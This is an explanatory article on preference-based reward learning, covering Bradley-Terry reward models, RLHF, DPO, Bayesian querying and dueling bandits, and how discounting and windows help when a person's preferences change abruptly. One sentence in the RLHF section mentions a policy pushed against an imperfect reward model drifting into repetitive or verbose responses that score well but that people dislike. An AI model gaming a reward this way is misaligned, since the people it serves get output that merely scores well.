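# How preference-based reward learning copes with sudden changes in human preferences

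## How a reward is learned from comparisons

Preference-based reward learning uses machine learning to infer what a person wants from their choices between pairs of options. It tries to estimate a *reward function*, which assigns each option or behaviour a number for how much the person values it. A system with a good estimate can choose behaviour the person would score highly, without anyone having to write the reward function by hand. Engineers have applied the approach to video games, simulated and real robots and, since the early 2020s, the language models behind chatbots. Nearly all of these methods assume that the reward function stays the same while the person's choices are being collected.

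Suppose Marta owns a household robot that carries dishes from the kitchen to the dining room. It can go fast, passing close to a glass cabinet, or carefully, taking a longer route. Now and then it shows her two short clips of possible trips, and she taps the one she prefers. For a year she mostly chooses the fast route. Then her grandson, who has just learned to crawl, moves in, and from the next morning she wants the careful route. The robot has a year of answers in favour of speed and almost none against. Which route it takes depends on how the learner turns her answers into rewards, and the standard method ignores when she gave each answer.

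### Fitting a reward model

A *comparison* is one answer in which a person says which of two options they prefer. Comparisons show what somebody wants only indirectly, but more direct methods work less well. In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, a dissertation on robot learning, Bıyık (2022) points out that people struggle to guide a robot arm with many joints through a good demonstration, and cites research suggesting that people want a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) observe that people often find it much easier to judge two replies from a language model than to write the ideal one. However, each comparison carries very little information, so the learner needs many of them, and collecting them takes time.

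The usual bridge between hidden rewards and visible answers is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians, Bradley and Terry, published in 1952. It treats people as noisy judges: the better option wins more often, though not always. If options A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), the model sets

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

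The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose Marta's reward is 2 for the fast route and 1 for the careful one. The gap is 1, so she taps the fast clip with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. A gap of 3 would raise that to 0.95, and a gap of 0 would make it 0.5. Adding 10 to both rewards leaves the probability unchanged, so comparisons can reveal only differences between rewards. The model also predicts that about 27 taps in 100 will go to the careful route even though her preference for speed has not changed. This scatter is called *response noise*, and it makes one surprising answer weak evidence that a person has changed.

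The learner does not know r. It has a *reward model*, an estimate of the reward function with adjustable parameters. For a robot the estimate is often a weighted sum of features of the trip, such as speed and distance from obstacles. For a chatbot, engineers usually take a pretrained language model and add a small layer that turns its final internal state into a single score. Fitting the reward model means choosing the parameters that make the recorded answers as probable as possible. With y⁺ᵢ for the option the person chose in comparison i and y⁻ᵢ for the one they rejected, the quantity to maximise is the likelihood

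$$L(r) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \sigma\big(r(y_i^{+}) - r(y_i^{-})\big).$$

In practice, software minimises the sum of the negative logarithms, −log σ(r(y⁺ᵢ) − r(y⁻ᵢ)), which gives the same solution as maximising the likelihood. If the reward model scores the fast route 1 higher than the careful route, a tap for the fast route adds 0.31 to this loss and a tap for the careful route adds 1.31. Fitting adjusts the gap between the two rewards until the total loss is as low as possible. With a single pair of routes, if the fast route wins k of n comparisons, the fitted gap is log(k/(n − k)), so 73 wins in 100 give a gap of 0.99.

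Lambert writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised November 2026) that most preference tuning in language models and other AI systems uses Bradley-Terry reward models. Outside language, *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) starts from the same formula and an equivalent loss to compare trajectories, the sequences of states and actions that make up a behaviour.

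Researchers disagree about what the reward in the formula should measure when the options are clips of behaviour. Most work adds up the reward collected during the clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, think this is a mistake. In their example, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash, while another shows a car escaping the wall with a scrape. The sum favours the first clip because nothing bad has happened yet. They replace the sum with the clip's regret, meaning how far its decisions fall short of optimal ones, and regret better predicted the choices of people in their study. Their model still assumes that one hidden reward function underlies the whole dataset.

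### From reward model to behaviour

A reward model can only score behaviour, so the system also needs a *policy*, the rule by which it chooses what to do in each situation. The last step is to find a policy that scores well on the reward model, usually through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial, error and reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) was an influential early demonstration, in which non-experts compared pairs of clips from Atari games and simulated robots. The system learned the tasks with feedback on less than 1% of its interactions with the environment, and about an hour of a person's time was enough to teach it new and complex behaviours.

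Applied to language models, the same sequence goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The classic recipe is the one OpenAI used for its InstructGPT model in 2022. As Lambert recounts it, engineers first trained the model on roughly 10,000 worked examples of following instructions, then fitted a reward model to comparisons on about 33,000 prompts, then optimised the language model against that reward model on 31,000 prompts. The objective in the last stage is

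$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

where x is a prompt, y a response that the policy π produces, and π_ref the model as it stood before this stage. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new policy has moved from the old one, and τ sets how heavily that movement counts. The penalty is there because the reward model is only an estimate. Push hard enough against it and the policy drifts into responses that score well and that people dislike; Liu and colleagues mention repetitive and overly verbose ones.

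Preference datasets have since grown, and Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024, used about a million preference pairs. RLHF is now one component of a longer training process that also includes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. RLHF remains the part that deals with tone, style and other matters of taste, where people are probably most likely to change their minds.

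*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), or DPO, cut out the separate reward model. The trick is algebraic. For the penalised objective above, the best possible policy has a known form:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\tau},$$

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \tau \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \tau \log Z(x).$$

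Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless. But Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model needs nothing except that difference. Substituting it into the likelihood leaves a loss that involves only the policy:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\tau \log \frac{\pi(y^{+} \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{+} \mid x)} - \tau \log \frac{\pi(y^{-} \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{-} \mid x)}\right).$$

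If τ = 1 and a policy gives the chosen response twice its probability under the reference model and the rejected response half its probability, the implied reward gap is log 4, and the implied probability that a person prefers the chosen response is 0.8. Training adjusts the policy so that these implied probabilities fit the recorded comparisons as closely as possible. DPO does this without reinforcement learning, which reduced the compute it needed and made it very popular from late 2023. But it still fits a Bradley-Terry model, so it has the same basic problem when a person's preferences change, and outdated answers directly affect the policy.

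### Beliefs, questions and duels

The methods so far return a single best estimate. Bayesian reward learning keeps a whole probability distribution over possible reward functions and updates it after every answer. In Bıyık's notation, w stands for the parameters of the reward function and bⁱ(w) for the learner's belief about them after i answers. The rule is

$$b^{i}(w) \propto P\big(q^{(i)} \mid Q^{(i)}, w\big)\, b^{i-1}(w),$$

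with Q⁽ⁱ⁾ the question and q⁽ⁱ⁾ the answer. Suppose Marta's robot entertains just two hypotheses, that she favours speed by a gap of 1 or care by a gap of 1, and starts at even odds. Each tap for the fast route multiplies the odds in favour of speed by e, about 2.7, and each tap for the careful route divides them by the same factor. One fast tap takes the belief in speed from 50% to 73%, and two take it to 88%. The distribution tells the learner how unsure it is, at a computational cost that in practice limits the method to fairly simple reward functions.

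That uncertainty makes *active querying* possible, which means choosing the next question whose answer should be most informative given current beliefs. If p is the predicted probability that the person picks the first option, the information in the answer scales with p(1 − p) and with how much the two options differ in their features. A question with a predicted 95% outcome therefore yields about a fifth as much information as an evenly balanced one. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes a rougher rule used by Christiano and colleagues, who trained several models and asked about the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most. Bıyık compared a rule that tries to eliminate as many candidate reward functions as possible with one that maximises expected information. The first tended to produce pairs so alike that people could hardly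 tell them apart, and participants rated the second rule's questions as easier. Both rules base their predictions on earlier answers, which is a weakness once those answers are out of date.

The *dueling bandit* is a more abstract model of the same situation. In each round the learner offers two options from a menu and sees only which one wins. Every poor option it offers counts against it, so it has to choose well while it is still learning. In active querying, by contrast, the learner may ask about terrible options if the answers are informative. Most proofs about changing preferences use the dueling bandit setting or a close variant. *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (2025) extends it to tasks with a changing state, where the pair offered can affect what happens next and preferences may vary over time.

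### Where the fixed preference comes in

The likelihood does not include the date of each answer. Every factor in the product contains the same r, so the formula treats all n answers as the output of one reward function. The order of the factors does not affect the product, so shuffling Marta's taps across the year would not change the estimate. The same is true of the Bayesian update when w is fixed, and of the DPO loss. A learner that works this way is *stationary*, meaning it assumes that what the person wants does not change.

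The assumption is useful when it is true, because response noise averages out and the error of the estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of answers. After 100 taps on the two routes, the standard error of Marta's fitted gap is about 0.23, and 400 taps would halve it. If she really has one stable preference, discarding old answers makes the estimate less precise.

Suppose Marta reverses her preference halfway through 200 answers. The gap is +1 in favour of speed for the first 100 and −1 for the rest, and her choices match the model's predictions exactly, so she taps the fast route 73 times in the first batch and 27 times in the second. That makes 100 taps out of 200, so the fitted gap is zero, which would mean she does not care which route the dishes take. This estimate is wrong for both periods, yet the usual formula gives it a standard error of 0.14, smaller than it was after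 the first 100 answers.

Liu and colleagues discuss a related problem. The standard formula also assumes that everyone who supplies comparisons shares one preference mechanism. They don't, and ignoring their differences biases the reward model. A common fix gives each person a coefficient for how reliably their choices track the shared reward. This would do little for Marta, whose reversal in effect makes her two annotators. A single reliability score would make her look erratic, even though she was quite consistent both before and after the reversal.

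In *Right Now, Wrong Then*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) criticise RLHF and DPO for assuming that preferences are stationary. These methods give outdated answers the same weight as fresh ones, so they treat a change of preference as noise in the labels. It is harder to say how often this causes problems in deployed systems. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed eight people for two weeks and asked them to rate chatbot conversations immediately and again after acting on the advice. Of 182 conversations, 71 got a second rating. Trust changed most clearly, usually downwards, and participants attributed this more to checking the advice against the world than to the passing of time. Eight people is a very small sample, and a changed rating may not reflect a changed preference, since someone who learns that a hotel recommendation was bad may still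 want the same thing from a hotel. Still, these were real users, and a single immediate rating would have missed the revision.

One response is to collect more than people's choices. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proposes that a model infer the current reward function from a handful of recent comparisons supplied with the task, so that nobody has to retrain a reward model at every change. Choices alone don't provide enough information for this, so the paper also uses the time people take to answer, which carries information about how strongly they prefer one option. Son and colleagues use ordinary comparisons but add the date of each one to the formula, replacing r(x, y) with r(x, y, t). With a separate reward function for every moment, the learner would have only about one answer to fit each of them. Their method therefore discounts older answers, and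 their guarantees depend on a limit on how much the reward function can change.

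## What counts as an abrupt change of preference

Marta changed her mind overnight, which makes her an easy case. A general definition has to settle what stays fixed and for how long. Kolpaczki, Bengs and Hüllermeier (2022), in *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, give a clean version. They cut a history of T rounds into M stationary segments, separated by M − 1 *change points*. Within a segment, one fixed table of probabilities governs how often each option beats each other option. At a change point, a different table takes over. The same idea in terms of rewards is

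$$r_t = r^{(m)} \quad \text{for } \nu_{m-1} \le t < \nu_m, \qquad m = 1, \dots, M,$$

where ν₁ to ν_{M−1} are the change points, and ν₀ and ν_M simply mark the beginning and end of the history. An *abrupt change* is one completed at a single change point, with stable preferences before and after. The learner knows neither how many change points there are nor where they fall. Marta's history has two segments and one change point, the morning after her grandson moved in.

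Few people change their preferences in an instant, so a definition of abrupt change has to specify how quickly the change must happen. Researchers on *concept drift*, the study of data whose patterns change over time, have debated this for years. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) uses a strict definition in which every change has a start and an end, and an abrupt change has a width of zero. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) allows a short transition, up to a maximum length that depends on the application. It also requires a minimum stable period before and after the change, because otherwise a long run of small jumps would count both as many abrupt changes and as one slow one.

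For a preference learner, how abrupt a change is probably depends on how many answers the person gives while it happens, rather than how many days it takes. If Marta gradually comes to prefer the careful route over a week, but the robot only asks her on Sundays, she gives no answers during the shift, and the change is abrupt in the robot's data.

*Gradual drift* spreads the change over many small steps. Marta's gap in favour of speed might fall from +1 through 0 to −1 over three months. The drift literature distinguishes this from alternation between two fixed preferences in which the new one becomes more frequent over time. Midway through either transition, she would tap the fast route about half the time. If the robot could ask about only one pair of routes, and each answer were independent of the last, no number of taps would let it distinguish the two cases.

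The distinction between abrupt and gradual change matters because only an abrupt change creates a clear point at which the old answers stop being valid. Under gradual drift, answers become less accurate with age, so last week's are slightly wrong and last month's are worse.

### Counting changes and adding up distance

No learner can keep up with a person who wants something unrelated every round, so anyone proving a guarantee must first limit how much change to allow. One option is to limit the number of change points. The other is a *variation budget*, an upper limit on the total distance the reward parameters travel. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, brought the budget into the study of repeated choice under uncertainty, where they applied it to the average reward of each option. Son and colleagues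 apply it to the parameters θ behind the preferences:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \lVert \theta_{t+1} - \theta_t \rVert_2 \le B_T .$$

The two limits can give very different results. Suppose a person's weights on speed and care change from (1, 0) to (0, 1). A single jump covers a distance of √2, or about 1.41. If the weights instead move along a quarter circle in 33 equal steps, each step has length 2 sin(π/132), or about 0.048, and the total is about 1.57. Son and colleagues use this path in one of their simulations, with four copies of each weight, which doubles both distances. The table adds three more histories.

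| How the weights move | Number of changes | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) to (0, 1) in one jump | 1 | 1.41 |
| The same, along a quarter circle in 33 steps | 33 | 1.57 |
| The same, along a straight line in 33 steps | 33 | 1.41 |
| (1, 0) to (0.9, 0.1) in one jump | 1 | 0.14 |
| Ten full jumps back and forth | 10 | 14.14 |

The budget hardly separates a sudden reversal from a slow one, and along a straight line it doesn't separate them at all. The count does, but it gives a trivial nudge the same score as a complete reversal. Besbes and colleagues treat the budget's indifference as a strength, because one theorem then covers continuous movement and discrete shocks alike. That is fair, but it means that a guarantee stated in terms of the budget cannot take advantage of the long stable stretches that make abrupt changes easier to handle. (Some later theorems count only "significant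 shifts", roughly those that leave no previously good option safe to keep choosing.)

How abrupt a change is also depends on its speed. Webb and colleagues define a drift rate as the distance covered per unit of time. The jump covers 1.41 in one step, about 30 times the quarter circle's maximum of 0.048 per step.

### What else can make the answers change

The definition concerns the reward function, but the learner observes only a person's answers, which can change for other reasons. Whether a change in answers counts as a change of preference depends partly on what the reward function takes as its input.

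A robot arm carries things across a kitchen. Its owner is happy for it to pass right above the stove when the stove is off, but wants it to keep its distance when the stove is hot. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, use this example to argue that her preference for safety over efficiency has not changed, and that the heat changes how much distance matters. Suppose the true penalty is a fixed weight times heat times closeness to the stove. A reward model that includes closeness but not heat will learn a weight of zero on a day when the stove is off and a large weight the next day when it is hot, which looks exactly like a change point. Relearning from scratch would be a mistake, because the stove will cool down again.

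Their remedy is to learn the effect of context separately. The robot shows the person two situations and asks in which one it better respects a feature, such as distance from the stove. The person can also answer "both equally", which teaches the robot that distance from a cold stove is irrelevant. With simulated users, the method then needed about a tenth as many ordinary preference questions as the methods they compared it with, not counting the earlier questions about context. In a separate study, twelve people also taught the robot their own contextual preferences.

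A missed context and a real change of preference can produce the same mistake. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) describes a user, Kate, who asks an assistant for her favourite drink. On the first day it is Coke. On the second day the assistant brings Coke again, and she explains that she prefers tea when she is sleepy. On the third day it brings tea, but her taste has moved to coffee. The assistant was confidently wrong both times, but after the second day it should add a condition to its memory and keep the Coke, whereas after the third it should replace an entry. Kate's choices alone would not show whether the assistant had missed a context or her preference had changed, so it helps to ask her why.

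**People who are still learning.** A person may have a fixed preference and not know it yet. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, mention a listener who has never tried a genre of music, a labeller who initially misunderstands the instructions, and someone demonstrating a task who gets better with practice. They tested what happens when a reward-learning system ignores this kind of learning, using simulated demonstrators in a 5 × 5 grid with 25 possible reward functions. After 181 demonstrations from a demonstrator who was still learning, a system that assumed the behaviour was not changing gave the true reward function a probability barely above the 4% expected from random guessing. Its inferences from the earliest demonstrations were the worst.

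Allowing for learning helped even when the system's assumptions about how the demonstrator learned were wrong. In one set of runs, it still gave the true reward function a probability of at least 20% across a wide range of incorrect assumptions. Changes in behaviour caused by learning can also be useful evidence of what a person prefers. In the smallest example, a person presses one of two buttons and gets an apple or a banana. If the buttons don't affect which fruit comes out, the presses of an expert who knows this reveal nothing about taste, but a novice who gets a banana and then switches buttons reveals quite a lot.

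The same problem arises when people give comparisons instead of demonstrations. *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2022) models a user who picks between two recommended items using her current estimate of her own tastes, then revises that estimate after trying the item she picked. Her errors depend on what the system has shown her, so they are not random noise. If she wrongly turns down an item she would love, she never tries it, so she turns it down again next time. The paper's algorithm can still learn from such a user, though its guarantee weakens as her learning slows and fails if she never converges. The experiments used synthetic data. The practical advice is to trust early answers about unfamiliar items less and to keep offering those items, rather than declare a change point when she finally likes one.

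**Somebody else is answering.** Kolpaczki and colleagues give two users sharing an account as an example of an abrupt shift. The preferences the learner sees do change abruptly, but neither person's preferences have changed, and discarding the first person's answers is wasteful if they will be back tomorrow. The learner should keep a separate reward model for each person and work out who is answering, which is sometimes possible without any extra information. *Guess Who Rated This Movie* (2014) looked at 54,000 Netflix users who had each rated more than 500 films, and identified 4,072 accounts as shared with high confidence from the ratings alone. However, in a test dataset containing both shared and single-user accounts, when the method flagged roughly 70% of the shared accounts, 40% of the accounts it flagged had only one user.

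A new pool of annotators raises the same problem on a larger scale. Son and colleagues list changes in the population being asked among the causes of preference drift, and their experiments with language models arguably simulate this rather than a change of mind. In some, one automatic judge labels the data before the change point and a different one does so afterwards. In others, survey answers shift gradually from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. This is a reasonable way to test an algorithm, but a company that replaces its annotators has to decide whose preferences the system should serve, because the newest answers are not automatically the ones to follow.

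If months of a system's own recommendations have altered what somebody wants, the reward function has changed, and the learner can detect and date the change like any other. Whether the learner should then serve the new preference is a separate and harder question.

**Response noise.** The amount of randomness in Marta's taps can also change. If she is tired and chooses as if the reward gap between the routes were 0.2 instead of 1, her share of fast taps falls from 73% to 55%. The Bradley-Terry formula has no separate term for tiredness, so a learner that fits only her reward weights will estimate smaller weights and may report a change point. Under this model, more noise can move her share towards 50% but not past it, so a lasting majority for the careful route needs another explanation.

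Annotators' reliability varies within a session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examined people who each labelled 200 images in a row, and found 18 whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points from the first half to the second. Most of the variation it chose to model was gradual, but one annotator changed abruptly. Accuracy was easy to measure because images have correct labels, which preferences lack. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the worse possibility that an annotator's state pushes answers in a consistent direction, which more answers would not average out. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some answers have no preference behind them at all. Two opposite answers of that kind do not show a change of preference. When reliability falls, the learner should give the affected answers less weight and leave the reward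 function unchanged, but telling noise from a change of preference is a separate statistical problem.

### Three hard cases

Suppose six hungry guests come to lunch on a Sunday while Marta's grandson is away. She wants the fast route all day, then goes back to the careful one on Monday. If the minimum stable period is an hour, Sunday is a separate segment with a change point on each side, but if it is a week, there are no change points. Webb and colleagues call such an episode a *blip* and compare it to a one-day sale at an online shop. They distinguish it from an outlier, which is a single odd observation. The robot should go fast on Sunday but keep its previous estimate, because it will be wrong on Monday if it adapts and can't restore the old model. If it asks only one question a day, Sunday's answer will look like noise, and the robot can do no better than ignore it. Run and Ding (2026)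 point out in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* that old evidence can still be valid, since a former situation may return. Somebody who moves regularly between a few familiar preferences is an extreme example.

Now suppose that Marta reverses on speed but still likes a quiet robot as much as ever. Her weights on speed and quietness go from (1, 1) to (−1, 1). This is a genuine change point, though a *partial* one in the terms of *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series* (2018), which contrasts it with a total change to unrelated parameters. With Δ for the difference between the two clips on each feature, the Bradley-Terry probability is

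$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(w_{\text{speed}}\,\Delta_{\text{speed}} + w_{\text{quiet}}\,\Delta_{\text{quiet}}\big).$$

If both clips are equally fast, the first term is zero, so an answer from before the change is as informative as one from after it. If one of the clips is quieter by 1, she picks it with probability 0.73 both before and after the change. A learner that discards all answers from before the change point loses this useful information. It should re-estimate the weight on speed and keep its estimate of the weight on quietness.

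Webb and colleagues suggest refining the old model after a small abrupt change and perhaps starting afresh after a large one. Size alone is a poor guide here, because this change covers a distance of 2, more than the 1.41 in the first row of the table, yet leaves half of what the robot had learned intact. The scope of a change, which they define as how many kinds of case it affects, seems more useful for this decision.

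The most difficult case is a change of belief. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes a person who wants a robot to reach a treasure on a grid as quickly as possible and compares two clips of it. In clip A, the robot takes one step and ends at the left edge. In clip B, it takes two steps towards the treasure. Someone who thinks the left edge is a dead end prefers B, but someone who thinks the grid wraps around, so that the robot reappears on the right next to the treasure, prefers A. If the person switches from one belief to the other, their answer flips but their aim stays the same.

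Marklund and Van Roy handle this by scoring a clip as the sum of the rewards collected in it plus V, the person's own estimate of the reward that will follow. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 and the person values B's final position at −3, so that B scores −5. If they value the left edge at −1 because they expect to wrap around, A scores −2 and they prefer A. If they value it at −10, A scores −11 and they prefer B. Only V differs between the two cases, but a model that adds up just the rewards within the clip can explain the flip only by changing the reward function. The regret model that Knox and colleagues favour takes the future into account, but it assumes that the person's beliefs are correct. If the person wrongly expects to wrap around, the model will infer that they want to be at the left edge for its own sake.

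Marklund and Van Roy prove that, under two axioms, a reward function fitted with their score reflects the person's long-run goals even if their beliefs are wrong, and a practical version recovered that function in their simulations. Their model has a single V, so if a belief changed halfway through the data, the model would presumably need a separate V for each period and the same reward function throughout. A robot that can tell a changed belief from a changed preference can also tell the person that the grid doesn't wrap around.

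Standard rational choice theory treats every change of preference as, roughly, a change of belief. It holds a person's fundamental preferences fixed and attributes any shift in which option they prefer to new information. *A model of non-informational preference change* rejects this as too narrow. In its model, an option has many dimensions, only some of which matter to a person at a given time, and experience can alter which ones do. That seems a plausible account of Marta, who knew before her grandson arrived that babies crawl and glass breaks. But she also resembles the owner of the stove, because she had always cared about children's safety and that concern had never applied to her dining room.

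Comparisons between two routes can't show which of these readings is right, and the robot doesn't need to distinguish them. Its reward model has no feature for a child on the floor, so for its purposes her reversal is an abrupt change, and her old answers about the two routes are outdated. If the model had such a feature, one stable reward function might fit the whole history of her answers, and the robot would also have a good basis for choosing a route when the boy moves out.

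## Why old answers outvote new ones, and what discounting does

Marta's old answers about the two routes are outdated, but the standard fit still gives them as much weight as her new ones. The longer the robot had been asking her questions before her preferences changed, the more slowly it recovers.

To get round numbers, make her preference stronger than in the earlier examples. For 200 answers she picks the fast route with probability 0.9, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 2.2. Then the probability drops to 0.1. After m more answers, the expected share of fast taps in the whole record is

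$$\frac{0.9 \cdot 200 + 0.1\,m}{200 + m}.$$

This reaches one half at m = 200. Until then, the reward model scores the fast route higher, so the robot keeps taking it, even though she has turned it down about 180 times since the change by that point. Response noise shifts the crossing point with a standard deviation of about 15 answers. At one question a day, recovery takes more than six months.

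With n old answers at probability p and new ones at probability q, the crossing comes after

$$m = n \cdot \frac{p - \tfrac12}{\tfrac12 - q}$$

answers, so recovery time is proportional to the length of the history. A robot with 2,000 old answers needs 2,000 new ones. If the new preference is milder than the old one, the wait is longer still: with q = 0.3, the 200 old answers hold out against 400 new ones. And crossing one half only gets the direction right. After 1,400 new answers at q = 0.1, the pooled share of fast taps is still 0.2, twice the true figure.

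The loss of a reward model with many features is a sum with one equally weighted term per answer. Although the model doesn't literally take a vote on each pair of routes, old answers can outweigh new ones in much the same way when the weight people place on a feature reverses.

A Bayesian learner does no better, even though it keeps track of its own uncertainty. Suppose the robot starts by treating every value of p as equally plausible. After 180 fast taps and 20 careful ones, its belief about p has a mean of 0.896 and a standard deviation of 0.021. The value 0.5 is more than 18 standard deviations below the mean, and the robot assigns a probability below 10⁻³³ to Marta preferring the careful route. Her first careful tap after the change moves the mean from 0.896 to 0.892, whereas the same tap would move it from 0.5 to 0.33 in a robot with no history.

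The mean again takes about 200 answers to reach one half. With only two hypotheses, p = 0.9 and p = 0.1, the failure looks more dramatic. Each answer multiplies or divides the odds by 9, so the first 200 push them to 9¹⁶⁰, more than 10¹⁵⁰ to 1. After the preference changes, the robot remains almost certain of the wrong hypothesis for nearly 200 questions, then switches within a few more. The calculation assumes that p never changes. Under that assumption it is correct, and a long record justifies a narrow belief.

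### Letting old answers fade

The simplest remedy is to make an answer count for less as it ages. With a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1, an answer that is k steps old gets weight γᵏ in the likelihood. Take γ = 0.95, with one step per answer. The weights of a long history add up to 1/(1 − γ) = 20, however long it is. After m new answers, the old ones hold a fraction γᵐ of the total weight, so the expected estimate is

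$$0.9\,\gamma^{m} + 0.1\,(1 - \gamma^{m}).$$

It crosses one half when γᵐ = ½, which gives m = ln 2 / (−ln 0.95) ≈ 13.5, so it takes 14 answers. This number doesn't depend on the length of the history. In the Bayesian version, the robot multiplies its counts of fast and careful taps by 0.95 before adding each new one, so its belief stops narrowing beyond a certain point.

The price is noise. The usual measure is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted answers that would give an equally precise estimate:

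$$\frac{\left(\sum_k \gamma^{k}\right)^2}{\sum_k \gamma^{2k}} = \frac{1+\gamma}{1-\gamma} = 39.$$

With discounting, even if Marta answered 2,000 questions without changing her mind, the robot's estimate would be only about as precise as if she had answered 39. This hardly matters for a strong preference. If she prefers one option with probability 0.9, the standard error is 0.048, and the estimate would almost never fall below one half. If she prefers it with probability 0.6, the standard error is 0.078, and the estimate favors the wrong option about one time in ten. That would almost never happen if the robot weighted all 2,000 answers equally. So while preferences are stable, discounting mainly harms the robot's estimates of mild preferences.

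A *sliding window* keeps the most recent W answers at full weight and drops the rest. A window of 39 has the same effective sample size as discounting with γ = 0.95, but it needs 20 new answers, instead of 14, before they outweigh the old ones. However, after 39 new answers the window has dropped every outdated one, while discounting still gives them 14% of the weight. The table assumes 2,000 answers before the change.

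| Rule | New answers until the estimate crosses one half | Effective sample in stable times |
|---|---|---|
| Pool everything | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Discount factor 0.99 | 69 | 199 |
| Window of 200 | 100 | 200 |
| Discount factor 0.95 | 14 | 39 |
| Window of 39 | 20 | 39 |
| Discount factor 0.90 | 7 | 19 |

For a discount factor near 1, the delay is always about a third of the effective sample, so no choice of γ improves both columns. Choosing γ amounts to guessing how often the person changes. (Restarting after a detected change tries to avoid the trade-off, at the risk of false alarms.)

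It also matters whether the discount applies per answer or per day. Suppose the robot asks one question a day, multiplies the weight of each past answer by 0.95 every day, and Marta goes away for two months. Her old answers keep their weights relative to each other, so the estimate doesn't change while she is gone. But their total weight falls from 20 to about 0.9, so her first answer after coming home counts for more than all her earlier ones combined. Daily discounting is sensible if people's preferences change while nobody is asking about them, but otherwise it wastes useful answers.

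### Non-stationary DPO

Son and colleagues brought discounting into the fine-tuning of language models with non-stationary DPO, or NS-DPO. Of the dated reward functions r(x, y, t), only the present one, at time T, matters for training the model. So the loss treats every answer as if it came from that function, and gives less weight to the answers for which this is probably less true:

$$-\sum_{i} \gamma^{\,T - t_i - 1} \log \sigma(\Delta_i),$$

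where tᵢ is the step at which the person answered comparison i, and Δᵢ is the implied reward gap from the ordinary DPO loss.

An answer from the last recorded step, T − 1, has weight 1, and as γ approaches 1 the method becomes ordinary DPO. In each training update, an old answer pushes the policy in the same direction as under DPO, but less strongly. Discounting adds one hyperparameter and almost no computation, which is a large part of its appeal.

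**What the theorem assumes.** The guarantee covers a simpler object than a real language model. The policy must be log-linear, meaning that it scores each response by a weighted sum of d fixed features and turns the scores into probabilities. The features and weights have bounded size, and the weights sum to zero so that only one set of them fits each policy. The reference model's responses must vary in every direction of the feature space, and every time step must supply some minimum number of comparisons. The weights may move in any way at all, provided the total distance stays within a variation budget B_T, and the learner must know B_T in advance. It then sets

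$$\gamma = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{B_T}{dT}} \qquad \text{and gets} \qquad \text{regret} = \tilde{O}\!\left(d\, B_T^{1/2}\, n^{-1/4}\right)$$

with high probability, where n is the number of comparisons and the tilde hides logarithmic factors. Regret here is the shortfall in expected reward at the present moment, compared with the best policy for the current penalised objective. It doesn't add up losses over time.

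The proof splits the estimation error into noise, which grows as the learner forgets faster, and tracking error from outdated answers, which grows as it forgets more slowly. The formula for γ balances the two. With the budget fixed, halving the bound takes 16 times as much data, compared with 4 times at the usual n⁻¹ᐟ² rate for a fixed reward function. Son and colleagues compare their rate with an earlier result for noisy but stationary preferences, which is also n⁻¹ᐟ⁴. The comparison is fair, but n⁻¹ᐟ⁴ isn't the best rate available when preferences don't change.

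The formula also gives the learner a longer memory when its history is longer. With two features and one jump from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a distance of 1.41, it gives γ = 0.92 for 100 time steps and γ = 0.992 for 10,000. A complete reversal would then take about 8 steps to show up in the first case and about 82 in the second. So a learner that follows the theory recovers more slowly when it has a longer history, with the delay growing as the square root of the history's length.

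As stated, the bound seems too strong for abrupt changes. If a person's preferences reverse immediately after their last recorded answer, their data look exactly like those of someone who never changed. No learner can serve both people well, yet the bound shrinks towards zero for both as the record grows. Some answers have to arrive after the change, and the listed assumptions don't require that. Adding up losses over time would avoid the problem, because a few bad steps after each jump average out over a long run, whereas a single evaluation at the end allows no such averaging.

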